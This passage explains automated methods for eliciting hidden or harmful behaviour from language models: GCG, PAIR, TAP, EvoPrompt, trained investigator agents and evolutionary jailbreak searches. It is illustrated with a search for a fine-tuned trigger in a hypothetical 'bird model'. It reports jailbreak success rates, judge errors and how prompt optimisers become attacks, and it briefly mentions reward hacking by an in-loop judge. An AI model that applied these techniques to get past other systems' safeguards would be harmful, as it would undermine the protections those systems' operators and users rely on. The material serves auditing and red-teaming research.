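| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 4% | 56.0 |
| Claude Instant 1.2 | 3% | 13.7 |
| Claude 2.1 | 0% | none |

On the two models whose weights were available, GCG reached 56% (Vicuna) and 2% (Llama-2).

The last column averages only the successful searches. Claude Instant's figure of 13.7 queries comes from three successes, and the other 97 searches ran to the limit of 90 queries. Counting the failed searches, PAIR used an average of about 88 queries per behaviour on Claude Instant and about 20 on Vicuna.

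All of these target models are old. Tan, Hsu and colleagues (2026) reran PAIR in *Diagnose Before You Refine* with only ten queries per request and got success rates of 39% on GPT-4.1-mini, 22% on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 2% on Claude Haiku 5.5. They kept Mixtral as the attacker model, so a newer one might do better.

The attacker model made a clear difference in the original tests too. Against Vicuna, Mixtral succeeded on 88% of behaviours, Vicuna itself on 78% and GPT-3.5 on 69%. Chao and colleagues suspect that safety training held GPT-3.5 back and that it was harder to make it follow the required output format. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) found, across more than 600 attacker-target pairs, that success depended on the capability gap between the two models. Attacker strength mattered enough that an expensive judge brought only limited benefit. Skills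 related to persuasion predicted a strong attacker better than scientific knowledge did.

Readable prompts often work on other models as well. Of the prompts that PAIR found on Vicuna, 27% also worked on GPT-4, compared with 4% of GCG's (on GPT-3.5, GCG was slightly ahead). This transfer is useful for jailbreaking, but a prompt that brings out the behaviour in unrelated models probably doesn't depend on the fine-tuning being studied.

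**The judge's errors.** Chao and colleagues compared six possible judges with the majority vote of three human annotators on 100 prompts and responses. GPT-4 agreed with the annotators most often (88%), but it counted 16% of the responses they had marked as failures as successes. Llama Guard agreed on 76%, counted 7% of the failures as successes and missed 47% of the successes. Chao and colleagues chose Llama Guard because they considered false successes worse than missed ones, and because anyone can rerun an open model. Missing so many successes makes the search discard prompts that worked.

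A search that stops at the first success gives the judge up to 90 chances to make a mistake. If the 7% error rate applied independently to every failed attempt, nearly every search would end in a false success. But the judge passed none of the roughly 9,000 attempts on Claude 2.1. The errors must therefore cluster in certain kinds of response, presumably borderline ones rather than plain refusals.

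Repeated revision can also inflate scores. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024) had a language model revise essays using a judge's feedback. The judge in the loop came to rate the revised essays much higher than human raters did, while scores for the same essays from a judge outside the loop stayed close to the human ratings. PAIR's judge is less exposed to this because it sees one attempt at a time. Still, rescoring the final prompt with a judge that took no part in the search takes very little extra work.

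### What the feedback adds

PAIR's defining feature is that the attacker model uses failed attempts to revise its prompts. The original experiments provide less evidence than one might expect that this helps.

Chao and colleagues removed parts of the attacker model's instructions and repeated the search on Vicuna. The success rate fell from 93% to 87% without the written assessment, and to 76% without the example prompts. But the default setup scored 88% in another of their comparisons, so the six-point drop from removing the assessment is barely larger than the five-point difference between two runs of the same method. In both tests, the attacker model still received feedback in the form of its earlier prompts, the replies and the scores.

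The many early successes are evidence against this. The attacker model has no feedback in the first round, so any success there comes from its initial guess. If each of 30 initial guesses had an independent 5% chance of working, at least one would work 79% of the time. Comparing 30 streams of three rounds with 90 first attempts would isolate the effect of revision.

*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) provides better evidence by comparing PAIR with a descendant, TAP. TAP has the attacker model write several revisions of each prompt, removes off-topic ones before they reach the target model, and carries only the ten highest-scoring attempts into the next round. PAIR is the special case with one revision and no removal. On 50 harmful requests to GPT-4, TAP succeeded on 90% with a mean of 28.8 queries, while PAIR succeeded on 60% with a mean of 39.6.

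They also tested TAP on GPT-4 Turbo with only one revision per prompt, repeating the search up to 40 times to make up for the smaller number of attempts. The success rate fell from 84% to 48%, although this version used more queries on average (33.1 against 22.5), so extra attempts alone don't explain TAP's advantage. Building on the best attempts so far seems to help, at least when the judge distinguishes a near miss from a plain refusal.

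### Eliciting a behaviour without asking for it

Chao and colleagues built PAIR for requests that the target model declines. The prompt is supposed to contain the request, and the judge only checks whether the response fulfils it. A *spontaneous behaviour* is one the model shows without being asked, like the bird model's remark about a heron in an answer about something else. An unmodified PAIR search for this bird behaviour would end in the first round, because the attacker model would write "Mention a bird in your answer" and the target model would comply.

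The search therefore needs a *no-direct-request condition*. The attacker model's instructions have to rule out prompts that ask for the behaviour or name it, and also prompts that set up a role or scene in which any model would show it. Instructions alone are unlikely to hold for long. The attacker model is trying to raise its score, and a request for a page from a nature diary raises it without using the word "bird". The judge therefore has to mark such prompts down. One way to do this is

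$$s(x, y) = b(y)\,\big(1 - d(x)\big),$$

where $b(y)$, from 0 to 10, is how clearly the response shows the behaviour and $d(x)$, from 0 to 1, is how strongly the prompt asks for it or invites it. Multiplying works better here than subtracting a penalty, because a direct request then scores zero however many birds appear in the response.

The factor $d(x)$ is a guess about how an ordinary model would respond to the prompt. A tester who has a control model can measure this instead, by sampling a few of its responses and counting the birds in them. This takes more calls but catches invitations that a judge may overlook. A judge can also check the prompt before it reaches the target model, at the point where TAP removes off-topic prompts, so that direct requests don't use up the query budget.

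In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) show that a language model can write useful tests for spontaneous behaviours. Their tool takes a description of a behaviour, writes scenarios meant to bring it out, plays the user in each one and has a judge score how strongly the behaviour appears, from 1 to 10. They tested it on ten versions of Claude models, each with a quirk written into a hidden system prompt. For nine quirks, Bloom gave clearly higher scores to the quirky version than to the ordinary one. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model showed about as often.

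The model conducting the conversation mattered here too. For one quirk, steadily increasing pep, the quirky and ordinary versions differed by about six points with most of the models tested, but by only one point with GPT-5. All these quirks came from instructions that were present in every conversation. A behaviour that depends on a particular phrase is harder to elicit, because it may never appear in a scenario without that phrase.

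### A worked search for the bird habit

Suppose a tester has heard that the bird model sometimes brings up birds for no reason, but doesn't know about "on a clear morning". The tester runs PAIR with the score above and counts 8 or higher as a success. One stream might go as follows, with invented scores.

| Round | Attacker model's reasoning | Prompt | Birds in the response | $b$ | $d$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
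| 1 | Start with an everyday outdoor scene. | Describe a walk in the park at first light. | Ducks and a blackbird | 10 | 0.8 | 2 |
| 2 | The park invited birds. Switch to a practical question. | What should I pack for a train journey? | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Packing alone brought no birds. Keep the question, but bring back the early hour. | My train leaves on a clear morning. What should I pack? | A heron, after the packing list | 10 | 0.1 | 9 |

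The first response has the most birds, but its prompt encouraged them. The second prompt doesn't encourage birds, and its response has none. The third prompt combines the first two, which the attacker model could do only because both failed attempts were in its conversation.

The stream made three calls each to the attacker model, the target model and the judge, nine in all. If it was one of 30 streams running in step, and no other stream succeeded earlier, the whole search made 90 calls to each, or 270 in total. To check the result, the tester could sample ten responses to the final prompt from the bird model and ten from a control model and have the judge score them, which adds 40 calls.

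The example also depends on luck. The second score of 0 gave the attacker model almost no information, and the model could just as easily have brought back the park. In a real search for a rare behaviour, most scores are zero and the revisions become guesses. To deal with this, *BLOOM-WILT* uses an auditor model that revises its conversational strategy each round based on the scores of earlier conversations, much as in PAIR. It also steers the sampling of the target model's responses, so that those relevant to the behaviour turn up before others that were equally probable under the model. Across four target models and eight behaviours, it did better than the standard auditor in 30 of 32 combinations. Because it changes both the prompts and the sampling, the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from revising the strategy.

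### Investigators that learn to search once

PAIR starts from scratch for every new goal. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li and colleagues instead did most of the searching during training. Their *investigator* is a language model that takes a description of the desired output and directly writes a prompt to elicit it. Both the investigator and its main target were versions of Llama-3.1 8B.

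Finding a prompt that produces a given response is hard, so Li and colleagues trained an investigator model to do it. They collected prompts from existing data sets and recorded the target model's response to each, which took one call per prompt. The investigator then learned to predict the prompt from the response. In one experiment they used a million such pairs. After this supervised training, the investigator wrote prompts on the right subject, but these prompts seldom made the exact response likely.

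**Preference optimisation.** Next the investigator wrote several prompts for each wanted response $y$. The researchers paired these up and, in each pair, called the prompt that made $y$ more probable the winner, $x^w$, and the other the loser, $x^l$. They then trained the investigator with direct preference optimisation (DPO). Let $\Delta(x)$ be the amount by which this training has raised the log-probability of a prompt:

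$$\Delta(x) = \log p_\theta(x \mid y) - \log p_{\text{ref}}(x \mid y).$$

DPO maximises

$$\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(x^w) - \Delta(x^l)]\big).$$

Here $p_\theta$ is the investigator, $p_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed earlier copy of it, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training raises the probability of winners relative to losers, and $\beta$ controls how close the investigator stays to the copy. Repeating the process with fresh prompts improved the results up to a point, but after too many repetitions, performance could drop sharply and the investigator produced gibberish.

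**A penalty on strategies already found.** To keep the prompts from settling on "Repeat after me", Li and colleagues trained a series of investigators, each with the reward

$$r_i(x, y) = \log p_m(y \mid x) - \lambda \log \bar{p}_{i-1}(x \mid y),$$

where $\bar{p}_{i-1}$ is the average of the earlier investigators. The more likely they were to write a prompt, the less it now earns.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the wanted response is "A robin was singing" and $\lambda = 0.5$. The prompt "Repeat after me: a robin was singing" makes the response almost certain, with a log-probability of −0.1. But the earlier investigators often wrote prompts like this and assign it a log-probability of −6, so its reward is −0.1 + 0.5 × 6 = 2.9. An opening line about dawn in an orchard gives the response a log-probability of only −2, but the earlier investigators assign that prompt a log-probability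 of −30, so its reward is −2 + 0.5 × 30 = 13. Nonsense would earn an even larger novelty bonus, which is one reason the investigator has to stay close to a fluent model.

This scheme is a form of Frank–Wolfe optimisation, which breaks a hard problem into a series of simpler ones and averages their solutions. In a test on 4,096 passages written by the target model, the combined investigators did worse on average than the one trained by DPO alone, but better when only the best of several prompts was counted. The second comparison is probably more relevant, because a tester can nearly always try several prompts.

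The table gives attack success rates on Llama-3.1 8B, measured as the percentage of goals for which the best of 25 prompts succeeded. The goals were 50 harmful requests, 3,600 false claims to endorse from a collection of common misconceptions, and 3,804 descriptions of aberrant behaviour from a psychiatric manual.

| Investigator | Harmful requests | Hallucinations | Aberrant behaviours |
|---|---|---|---|
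| Supervised training only | 42 | 81.7 | 75.5 |
| First round of DPO | 98 | 83.7 | 80.6 |
| All rounds combined | 98 | 85.2 | 80.7 |

DPO more than doubled the success rate for harmful requests, and it reached 100% in another of the paper's evaluations. For the other goals, DPO added only a few percentage points. The target model had no trained refusal for those goals, and 25 reasonable prompts on the right subject were usually enough.

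The prompts for harmful requests also worked on some models not used in training. They succeeded on 98% of requests to the larger Llama-3.3 70B, up to 28% on GPT-4o and 26% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. However, the supervised data came from real conversations, which may include jailbreaks written by people. When Li and colleagues used synthetic conversations, the success rate stayed at 100% on Llama-3.1 8B but dropped to at most 8% on GPT-4o and 0% on Claude. The transfer to those two models may therefore come more from human-written jailbreaks in the data than from the investigator's training.

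The hallucination rate needs care for a different reason, which is that the rubrics don't prohibit the investigator from requesting the behaviour directly. In one example, the investigator asks how matadors provoke a bull, and the target model repeats, unprompted, the myth that the colour of the cape plays a part. In another, the investigator writes as someone bitten by a vampire, and the target model continues the story, which counts as endorsing the claim that vampire bites turn people into vampires. Most chat models would probably play along. The 85% rate includes both kinds of case. Llama-3.1 8B was also both target and judge in these tests, so any misconception in the model could affect both the response and the score.

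Training the investigator model took a machine with eight data-centre graphics cards. That is worthwhile for pursuing thousands of goals on one target model, but PAIR is simpler for testing a single suspected behaviour. A smaller investigator can reduce the computation needed, and one with one billion parameters still succeeded on 84% of the harmful requests.

Like PAIR, investigators trained with reinforcement learning struggle when a behaviour is so rare that nearly every response scores zero. According to its entry in 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, the research lab Transluce has since trained investigators to write realistic prompts using a "propensity bound", a lower limit on how often and how strongly a behaviour occurs. The talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* explains that the method samples responses from a separate proposal model to get a smoother reward.

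A standard bound of this type shows why that helps. Let $c(y)$ be the probability that the judge accepts a response, and let $q$ be the proposal model, for example the target model with an added instruction to mention a bird. Then

$$\log \sum_y p_m(y \mid x)\,c(y) \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\big[\log c(y) + \log p_m(y \mid x) - \log q(y \mid x)\big].$$

The left side is the logarithm of how often the plain prompt produces the behaviour, which sampling can't measure when the rate is one in a million. The right side uses responses that contain birds and measures how probable they are under the target model without the instruction. A prompt that makes such responses a thousand times more likely scores higher even if no bird has appeared yet, and the searcher doesn't have to specify which bird in advance. The calculation requires the target model's probabilities for text it didn't generate,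 which many commercial APIs don't provide.

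## EvoPrompt: breeding a population of prompts

Guo and colleagues built EvoPrompt to raise scores on ordinary tasks. To search for a fine-tuned behaviour, a tester keeps the same cycle of breeding and selecting prompts but replaces task accuracy with a behaviour score.

For the bird model, the development examples could be everyday questions about tax returns and train times, and each candidate prompt a sentence that goes in front of every question. If $D$ is the set of questions and the target model answers each one $K$ times, the fitness of prompt $x$ is

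$$S(x) = \frac{1}{|D|\,K} \sum_{q \in D} \sum_{k=1}^{K} s(x, y_{q,k}).$$

Here $s$ is the judge's score for one response, scaled from 0 to 1. As in the PAIR search, a prompt loses marks if it asks for birds or invites them.

Unlike PAIR's attacker model, the model that writes the new prompts receives only the parent prompts. The target model's responses affect the search only through the scores.

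### Two ways to breed prompts

EvoPrompt has two versions, each modelled on a standard evolutionary algorithm. Both start by scoring a population of $N$ prompts, some written by people and some by a language model.

**Genetic algorithm.** One generation runs as follows.

1. Draw two parents at random, giving each prompt a chance proportional to its score: $P(x_i) = S(x_i) / \sum_j S(x_j)$. This is called roulette-wheel selection.
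2. Have the language model write a new prompt that combines parts of both parents (crossover).
3. Have it change some of the wording (mutation).
4. Repeat until there are $N$ new prompts, score them, and keep the best $N$ of the old and new prompts together.

**Differential evolution** was designed for vectors of numbers. For each vector $u$ in the population, it takes three others, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and computes $v = a + \gamma(b - c)$, where $\gamma$ is a fixed scaling factor. It then builds a trial vector with some entries from $u$ and the rest from $v$, and replaces $u$ if the trial scores better. Subtracting one sentence from another has no obvious meaning, so Guo and colleagues turned the arithmetic into instructions for a language model.

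1. Take one prompt as the base. Draw two others at random and have the language model list the parts in which they differ.
2. Have it rewrite only those parts.
3. Work the rewritten parts into the best prompt found so far.
4. Cross the result with the base prompt.
5. Score the new prompt and keep either it or the base prompt, whichever is better.

The shared parts are left alone because the population consists of prompts that have done well, so wording they have in common probably helps. On a test of telling subjective from objective sentences, accuracy fell from 75.6% to 69.9% when the language model could rewrite everything. It fell by about as much when a random prompt replaced the best one in the third step.

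In the genetic algorithm, every prompt competes with all the others for a place in the population, whereas in differential evolution a prompt competes only with its own offspring, so a weak but unusual prompt can survive for longer.

### The original results

Guo and colleagues optimised prompts for two models, Alpaca-7B and GPT-3.5, and used GPT-3.5 to write the new prompts for both. They used 31 data sets, a population of 10 prompts and 10 generations. A classification task had 200 development examples, so a search took about 20,000 model calls, compared with 90 for PAIR and 256,000 for GCG.

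The table shows Alpaca's percentage accuracy on five classification tasks. The first column of results gives the accuracy with the best human-written prompt in the comparison. APE is an earlier optimiser that has a language model propose many prompts and then generate variants of the good ones.

| Task | Best human-written prompt | APE | EvoPrompt, genetic | EvoPrompt, differential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
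| Film reviews, two classes | 93.7 | 93.5 | 95.1 | 94.8 |
| Film reviews, five classes | 48.6 | 46.3 | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| News topics | 70.6 | 71.8 | 72.8 | 73.8 |
| Question types | 55.0 | 58.7 | 64.0 | 63.7 |
| Subjective or objective | 52.6 | 64.2 | 70.6 | 75.6 |

On two other sets of reviews, all these methods scored within a point of each other. The large gains were on tasks where the human-written prompts did badly. On the last task in the table, which has only two possible answers, those prompts did little better than guessing.

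The genetic version did slightly better on some of the review tasks, and differential evolution did better on news topics, subjectivity and summarisation. On 22 hard reasoning tasks, differential evolution raised GPT-3.5's accuracy by 3.5 points on average and by up to 25 on a single task, while the genetic version raised it by 2.5 on average and by up to 15. Those reasoning results come from a single run, and the development questions were a sample of the test questions, which may have inflated both versions' scores.

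These models are old, and current ones probably depend less on the exact wording of an instruction, but the winning prompts are still instructive. For the five-class reviews, the best prompt told the model to have a friend give an opinion of a film they had just seen. Few people would have thought of that, but anyone can read it, which is an advantage over a GCG string for working out what a model responds to.

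### One generation on the bird model

Suppose a tester starts with four opening sentences, adds each to the start of the same 20 everyday questions, and collects one response each time. The judge marks a response 1 if it mentions a bird and 0 otherwise, and none of the sentences invites mentions of birds strongly enough to lose marks. All the numbers are invented.

| | Prompt | Answers with a bird | Fitness | Chance at each draw |
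|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | I'm writing this on a cold morning. | 4 | 0.20 | 50% |
| B | I'm writing this on a clear evening. | 2 | 0.10 | 25% |
| C | It is first light here. | 2 | 0.10 | 25% |
| D | My train was late last night. | 0 | 0.00 | 0% |

The genetic algorithm draws four pairs of parents and produces four new prompts.

| Parents | New prompt | Fitness |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | I'm writing to you on a clear morning. | 0.90 |
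| A and C | It's cold here at first light. | 0.15 |
| B and C | It is a clear evening and the light is going. | 0.05 |
| A and A | I'm typing this on a chilly morning. | 0.15 |

Prompts A and B each contain half of the trigger, "on a clear morning", and crossover combines them in one step. GCG can't do this if changing either word alone increases the loss. The generation took 160 responses from the target model (including those for the starting prompts), 160 calls to the judge and four calls to the model that writes the prompts.

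The four surviving prompts score 0.90, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.15. All of them are about mornings or first light, and the prompts about evenings and trains are gone. The top-scoring prompt now has a 64% chance of being chosen at each draw. That is fine if it contains the trigger, but it would have the same chance if its high score were due to luck.

In differential evolution, when D is the base, the language model might instead contrast B with C and rewrite "clear evening" as "clear day" and "first light" as "dawn". It might then put "clear" into the best prompt, A, and cross the result with D to get "My train was late on a clear morning." If this scores 0.85, it replaces D, while A, B and C stay until their own offspring score higher.

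### Fitness when the behaviour is rare

The example worked because half of the trigger already produced a few birds. If the model responds only to the complete phrase, all four starting prompts score zero and the roulette formula divides zero by zero. A program can avoid the error by choosing parents at random, but the scores then don't guide the search. Differential evolution has the same problem because every comparison between a base prompt and its offspring is a tie. In both cases, the search only rewrites the starting prompts at random.

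This can easily last for a whole run. With 10 starting prompts, 10 generations of 10 new prompts and 20 responses to each prompt, the target model produces 2,200 responses. If one response in 10,000 shows the behaviour, there is an 80% chance that none of the 2,200 will.

One lucky response can be nearly as bad. If a single prompt scores 0.05 and the rest score zero, the formula makes that prompt both parents of every new prompt. Adding a small constant $\varepsilon$ to each score makes the chance of selection proportional to $S(x_i) + \varepsilon$, so the other prompts can still be chosen.

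A finer score may help more. The judge could give partial credit for any animal, or a tester with access to token probabilities could use a propensity bound. But partial credit can mislead the search, because a prompt about a farm will produce many mentions of animals even if it has nothing to do with the trigger.

**The starting population.** The choice of starting prompts made little difference to EvoPrompt's accuracy when sorting film reviews into five classes. Starting from the ten worst candidates, the genetic version reached 47.8% and differential evolution 48.6%, compared with 49.6% for both when starting from the ten best. But all those prompts described the task and got some answers right. In a search for an unknown trigger, the first prompts may do neither. Ten paraphrases of one sentence would test roughly one hypothesis, so the prompts should vary in things that might affect the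 model's behaviour, such as the time of day, the user's occupation, the language and the format.

*Compositional Evolutionary Probing of LLM Safety Alignment* supports this emphasis with six evolutionary searches against Llama 3 8B Instruct. The searches differed only in the pool of phrases and other building blocks they used to assemble prompts, and the composition of the pool markedly affected the results.

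**Samples per prompt.** When responses vary, a prompt's score is only an estimate. In the worked example, A beat B by four birds to two, which could easily be chance. A high score by luck becomes more likely as the search tests more prompts. If 100 prompts each produce a bird 5% of the time, and each gets 20 responses, there is about an 80% chance that at least one will score 20% or more. The genetic algorithm keeps a prompt's old score for as long as the prompt survives. This did no harm in the original experiments on Alpaca, which used greedy decoding and so got the same response every time. With sampled responses, it preserves lucky scores, so the tester should score the survivors again in each generation.

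Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*, measured how much repeated sampling helps prompt optimization. They had GPT-4o write 384 attack prompts and ran each one 50 times to get its success rate. They then picked pairs of similar prompts with very different rates and had a language model use the contrast to improve the instructions for writing attacks. The improved instructions produced prompts with higher success rates. The improvement was smaller when the researchers rated each prompt on a single try. The same model wrote the attacks, answered them and judged the answers, so the size of the effect may differ in other set-ups.

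Sampling fifty responses for every candidate would use up most query budgets. It takes fewer queries to sample five from each, then fifty more from any prompt that shows the behaviour at all. The final prompts need fresh responses either way, like those Chowdhury and colleagues sampled for their catalogue, which includes behaviours found by evolving prompts.

**Average or best case.** Suppose the judge gives graded scores. One prompt scores 0.3 on every response because the model always mentions trees and open skies. Another scores 1.0 on one response in 20, where the model makes a clear, unprompted remark about a heron, and 0 on the rest. The first prompt ranks higher by average score (0.3 against 0.05), but the second ranks higher by best score. The second is more useful for finding a rare behaviour.

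With a yes-or-no judge, the choice between the best-case and average scores matters less. If a prompt produces the behaviour at rate $r$, the chance of seeing it at least once in $K$ responses is $1 - (1 - r)^K$, which rises with $r$, so in expectation both scores rank prompts in the same order. With 50 responses, rates of 0.1% and 1% give expected best-case scores of 0.05 and 0.39, but rates of 10% and 90% both give scores close to 1, so the best-case score doesn't separate good prompts from excellent ones. A reasonable plan is to use the best-case score until the behaviour appears and then switch to the average, especially if the aim is a phrase that works with any question.

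In *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025), the number of responses sampled per request changed which model looked safer. The researchers ran GCG on 100 harmful requests and counted a success if any sampled response passed the judge. With one response per request, the success rate was 20% on Gemma 3 1B and 37% on Llama 3.1 8B. With 50 responses, it was 87% on Gemma and 79% on Llama.

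They also measured how much the optimisation itself contributed by comparing the prompts from each step with the first prompt. Of the five attacks they tested, only GCG and, to a lesser extent, PAIR consistently produced better prompts over time. AutoDAN, the genetic algorithm among the five, did not, but its handwritten starting prompts already worked so well on two of the four models that there was little left to improve. One AutoDAN step used as much computation as sampling 322 responses. A tester should therefore sample more responses to the existing prompts before running another generation.

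Selection tends to fill a population with variants of one successful prompt. Early versions of the evolutionary search in *ToxSearch* (Shelar and Desell, 2025) kept the population at a fixed size, and the prompts quickly converged on a single topic and elicited no toxic responses. The final version lets the population grow and sets its thresholds relative to the best score so far. Any number of prompts can count as elite if they score within 30% of the best, and the search removes only those that score below 3% of it.

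*Diversifying Toxicity Search in Large Language Models Through Speciation* (Shelar and Desell, 2026) describes a later version that divides the population into species. It groups prompts by similarity, with 70% of the weight on their meaning and 30% on the kinds of toxicity in the responses. Each species holds at most 25 prompts and stops producing offspring after seven generations without progress. With species, the highest toxicity score rose from 0.47 to 0.73, and the prompts covered more topics. The 95th percentile barely changed (from 0.31 to 0.30), so the gain in toxicity was in the most extreme scores. The comparison used five runs of each version, one target model and one toxicity classifier.

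The extreme cases matter most in a search for a trigger. If a cluster of prompts about farms gets steady partial credit, separate species would keep it from crowding out a few prompts about the weather that have not scored yet.

### Evolutionary search in red teaming

Tools for improving ordinary prompts need very little adaptation to become attacks. In *When Prompt Optimization Becomes Jailbreaking*, Shamsi, Chekuru and colleagues (2026) used three optimisers from DSPy, a widely used programming framework for language models. One of them, GEPA, is an evolutionary method in which a second model reflects on earlier results. The researchers replaced the usual quality measure with a danger score from 0 to 1, assigned by GPT-5.1, and optimised the system prompt on 150 harmful questions. The table gives the mean danger score.

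| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen3-8B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting prompt | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.65 |
| MIPROv2 | 0.10 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| GEPA | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.73 |
| SIMBA | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.77 |

SIMBA came first on every model. Shamsi and colleagues rank GEPA second and MIPROv2 third, but their figures show MIPROv2 ahead of GEPA on Llama and Qwen. The optimisers also ran with different budgets (GEPA on its "light" setting, MIPROv2 on "medium"), so the ranking is weak evidence of which method is better.

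The rise on Qwen from 0.09 to 0.79 is too large to be noise, but the same judge guided the search and graded the outcome. The only human check was the researchers' own review of 25 responses. The starting prompt included an instruction to always answer the question, so the first row doesn't show how these models behave without a system prompt.

The models built by Kane and colleagues had a hidden behaviour that depended on a clause in the system prompt, so the system prompt is a natural choice to optimise for models like these. The penalty for direct requests is essential in this case, because a system prompt can be written to request the behaviour outright.

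**Which changes help.** In ToxSearch, Shelar and Desell tracked 12 ways of producing new prompts over ten runs, which provides evidence on mutation. Llama 3.1 8B wrote and answered the prompts. The table covers five of these methods. A prompt was invalid if, for example, the writing model refused to produce it or ignored the instructions.

| Way of changing the prompt | New prompts that became elite | Invalid | Elite among valid, non-duplicate prompts |
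|---|---|---|---|
| Replace a word with its opposite | 6.3% | 4.8% | 6.8% |
| Replace a word with a synonym | 5.9% | 12.6% | 7.0% |
| Paraphrase the whole prompt | 3.0% | 40.2% | 5.1% |
| Fuse two prompts | 2.1% | 55.7% | 4.6% |
| Write a new prompt after seeing the ten best | 8.3% | 44.0% | 15.0% |

Shelar and Desell recommend small word changes as the most reliable method. They advise sparing use of the method that writes a new prompt after seeing the ten best, which they say produces many invalid prompts and has high variance. Their figures support the first recommendation better than the second. The method they caution against produced the largest share of elite prompts, even counting the invalid ones, and its scores varied slightly less than those of most other methods. Few of these differences are firm. After correction for multiple comparisons, only one pair of methods differed significantly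 in the share of new prompts that became elite.

Many of the invalid prompts were probably refusals by a safety-trained model asked to write something toxic. A model asked for sentences about mornings is unlikely to refuse, so the ranking could be different for a harmless behaviour. More generally, every method lowered the toxicity score on average. Most offspring are worse than their parents, and the search advances only because selection keeps the exceptions. Without informative scores, mutation would tend to move a population away from its best prompts.

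When Shelar and Desell ran 437 elite prompts on six other models, mean toxicity fell from 0.34 to between 0.16 and 0.24. Part of this drop may be an artefact of ToxSearch taking only one response per prompt. The elite therefore includes some lucky prompts, which would probably score lower on a second try even on the original model.

*AgenticRed* (Yuan, Nöther and colleagues, 2026) evolves the programs that search for prompts, rather than the prompts themselves. GPT-5 reads an archive of attack systems with their success rates and writes the code for several new ones. Each new system runs on a small set of harmful requests, and only the best goes on to a full evaluation and joins the archive. Within six generations, the success rate against Llama-2-7B reached 96% of requests, compared with 60% for the best earlier method in the comparison. It reached 98% on Llama-3-8B and 100% on Qwen3-8B,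 compared with 75% and 47% for PAIR.

Five human annotators checked 200 responses. The judge's verdicts matched the majority's 88.5% of the time, but it passed a quarter of the responses that the annotators had marked as failures. The true success rates are therefore probably somewhat lower, though not by enough to close the gap with PAIR.

The starting population mattered here too. When Yuan and colleagues removed the stronger of the two systems in the initial archive, the search stopped improving after the second generation. The systems also lacked diversity. In the ten generations against Llama-2, all ten systems used prompt templates, and eight used a technique for suppressing refusals. The researchers attribute this to GPT-5's training on the research literature. All ten also used mutation and crossover, so GPT-5 had written a genetic algorithm into each program that the outer evolutionary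 search was breeding.

To encourage variety, Yuan and colleagues tried a different fitness measure, which rewards a system for successful prompts that differ in meaning from those already found. With this measure, the attacks kept becoming more varied over the generations. It would also suit a tester who has found one phrase that makes the bird model mention herons and wants to know whether there are others.

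## Choosing a method and reading its success rate

Whether to use GCG, PAIR or EvoPrompt depends on the tester's access to the target model and on what the tester can learn from a failed prompt. GCG can use small changes in the probability of a fixed string, PAIR needs informative replies, and EvoPrompt needs differences in score between prompts.

| | GCG | PAIR | EvoPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Weights and gradients | Text in, text out | Text in, text out |
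| Signal | Probability of a fixed string, with gradients to shortlist swaps | Replies and judge's scores, which the attacker model reads | Average score of each prompt over a set of questions |
| Calls to the target model in the original experiments | 256,000 evaluations of a fixed string | At most 90 responses | About 20,000 responses |
| Readability of the prompts | Mostly unreadable | Readable | Readable |
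| Target behaviours it suits | An exact output or a known opening | A behaviour that a judge can recognise in one response | A behaviour that should appear across many inputs |

The call counts measure different kinds of work. According to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), PAIR took an average of 34 seconds and about three cents' worth of API queries to find a jailbreak for Vicuna. GCG with default settings took 1.8 hours on a data-centre graphics card and used 72 GB of memory.

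*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) counts arithmetic operations instead, estimating that a model with $N$ parameters needs $2NL$ operations to process $L$ tokens. By that estimate, one GCG step with 512 candidates of 100 tokens each takes the target model as much computation as writing about 200 responses of 250 tokens. A full run of 500 steps takes as much as writing about 100,000 responses. If a tester used the same computation to sample responses to ordinary prompts, a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 responses would turn up about ten times.

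GCG also needs more computation on larger models. Across three sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the amount it needed to succeed on half the behaviours rose 20-fold. For PAIR, the amount rose 2.5-fold, partly because the attacker model and the judge stayed the same size.

### Three cases

Suppose a tester has the bird model's weights and suspects that training taught it to print "A robin was singing" word for word. GCG is the natural choice because the target string is known. The tester should remove the sentence's words from the shortlist so that the search is less likely to produce a prompt that asks the model to repeat the sentence.

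If the tester can reach the model only through an interface and knows only that it sometimes brings up birds for no reason, there is no fixed string to target, so PAIR is the better choice, with a judge that marks down direct requests. If every reply in the first round scores zero, the remaining queries are better used for first attempts about new subjects.

If fine-tuning has given a model a broad trait, such as preferring the countryside to the city in all sorts of conversations, one successful prompt reveals little about how far the trait extends, so the tester wants many prompts that differ in subject and style. EvoPrompt suits this case because it returns a population of prompts, which the tester can keep varied by evolving separate species or rewarding novelty. Once the tester knows what behaviour to look for, scenarios written from a description of it may be enough. Gupta and colleagues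 recommend Bloom for measuring how often a known behaviour appears.

### A comparison at equal compute

The BLOOM-WILT experiments of 2026 are among the few that give competing methods the same budget. They compared several ways of eliciting a behaviour without asking for it. The most detailed comparison tested whether Qwen3.5-4B would encourage self-harm. An auditor model wrote 100 scenarios and played the user for three turns in each. A judge rated every conversation from 0 to 10, giving lower ratings if the auditor had asked for the behaviour outright. The table gives the average rating as a percentage, which the researchers call behaviour presence.

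| Method | What it changes | Behaviour presence |
|---|---|---|
| One conversation per scenario | Nothing | 23.5% |
| Best-of-N | Keeps the highest-rated of several conversations | 51.0% |
| BEAST | Adds a suffix found by beam search | 31.7% |
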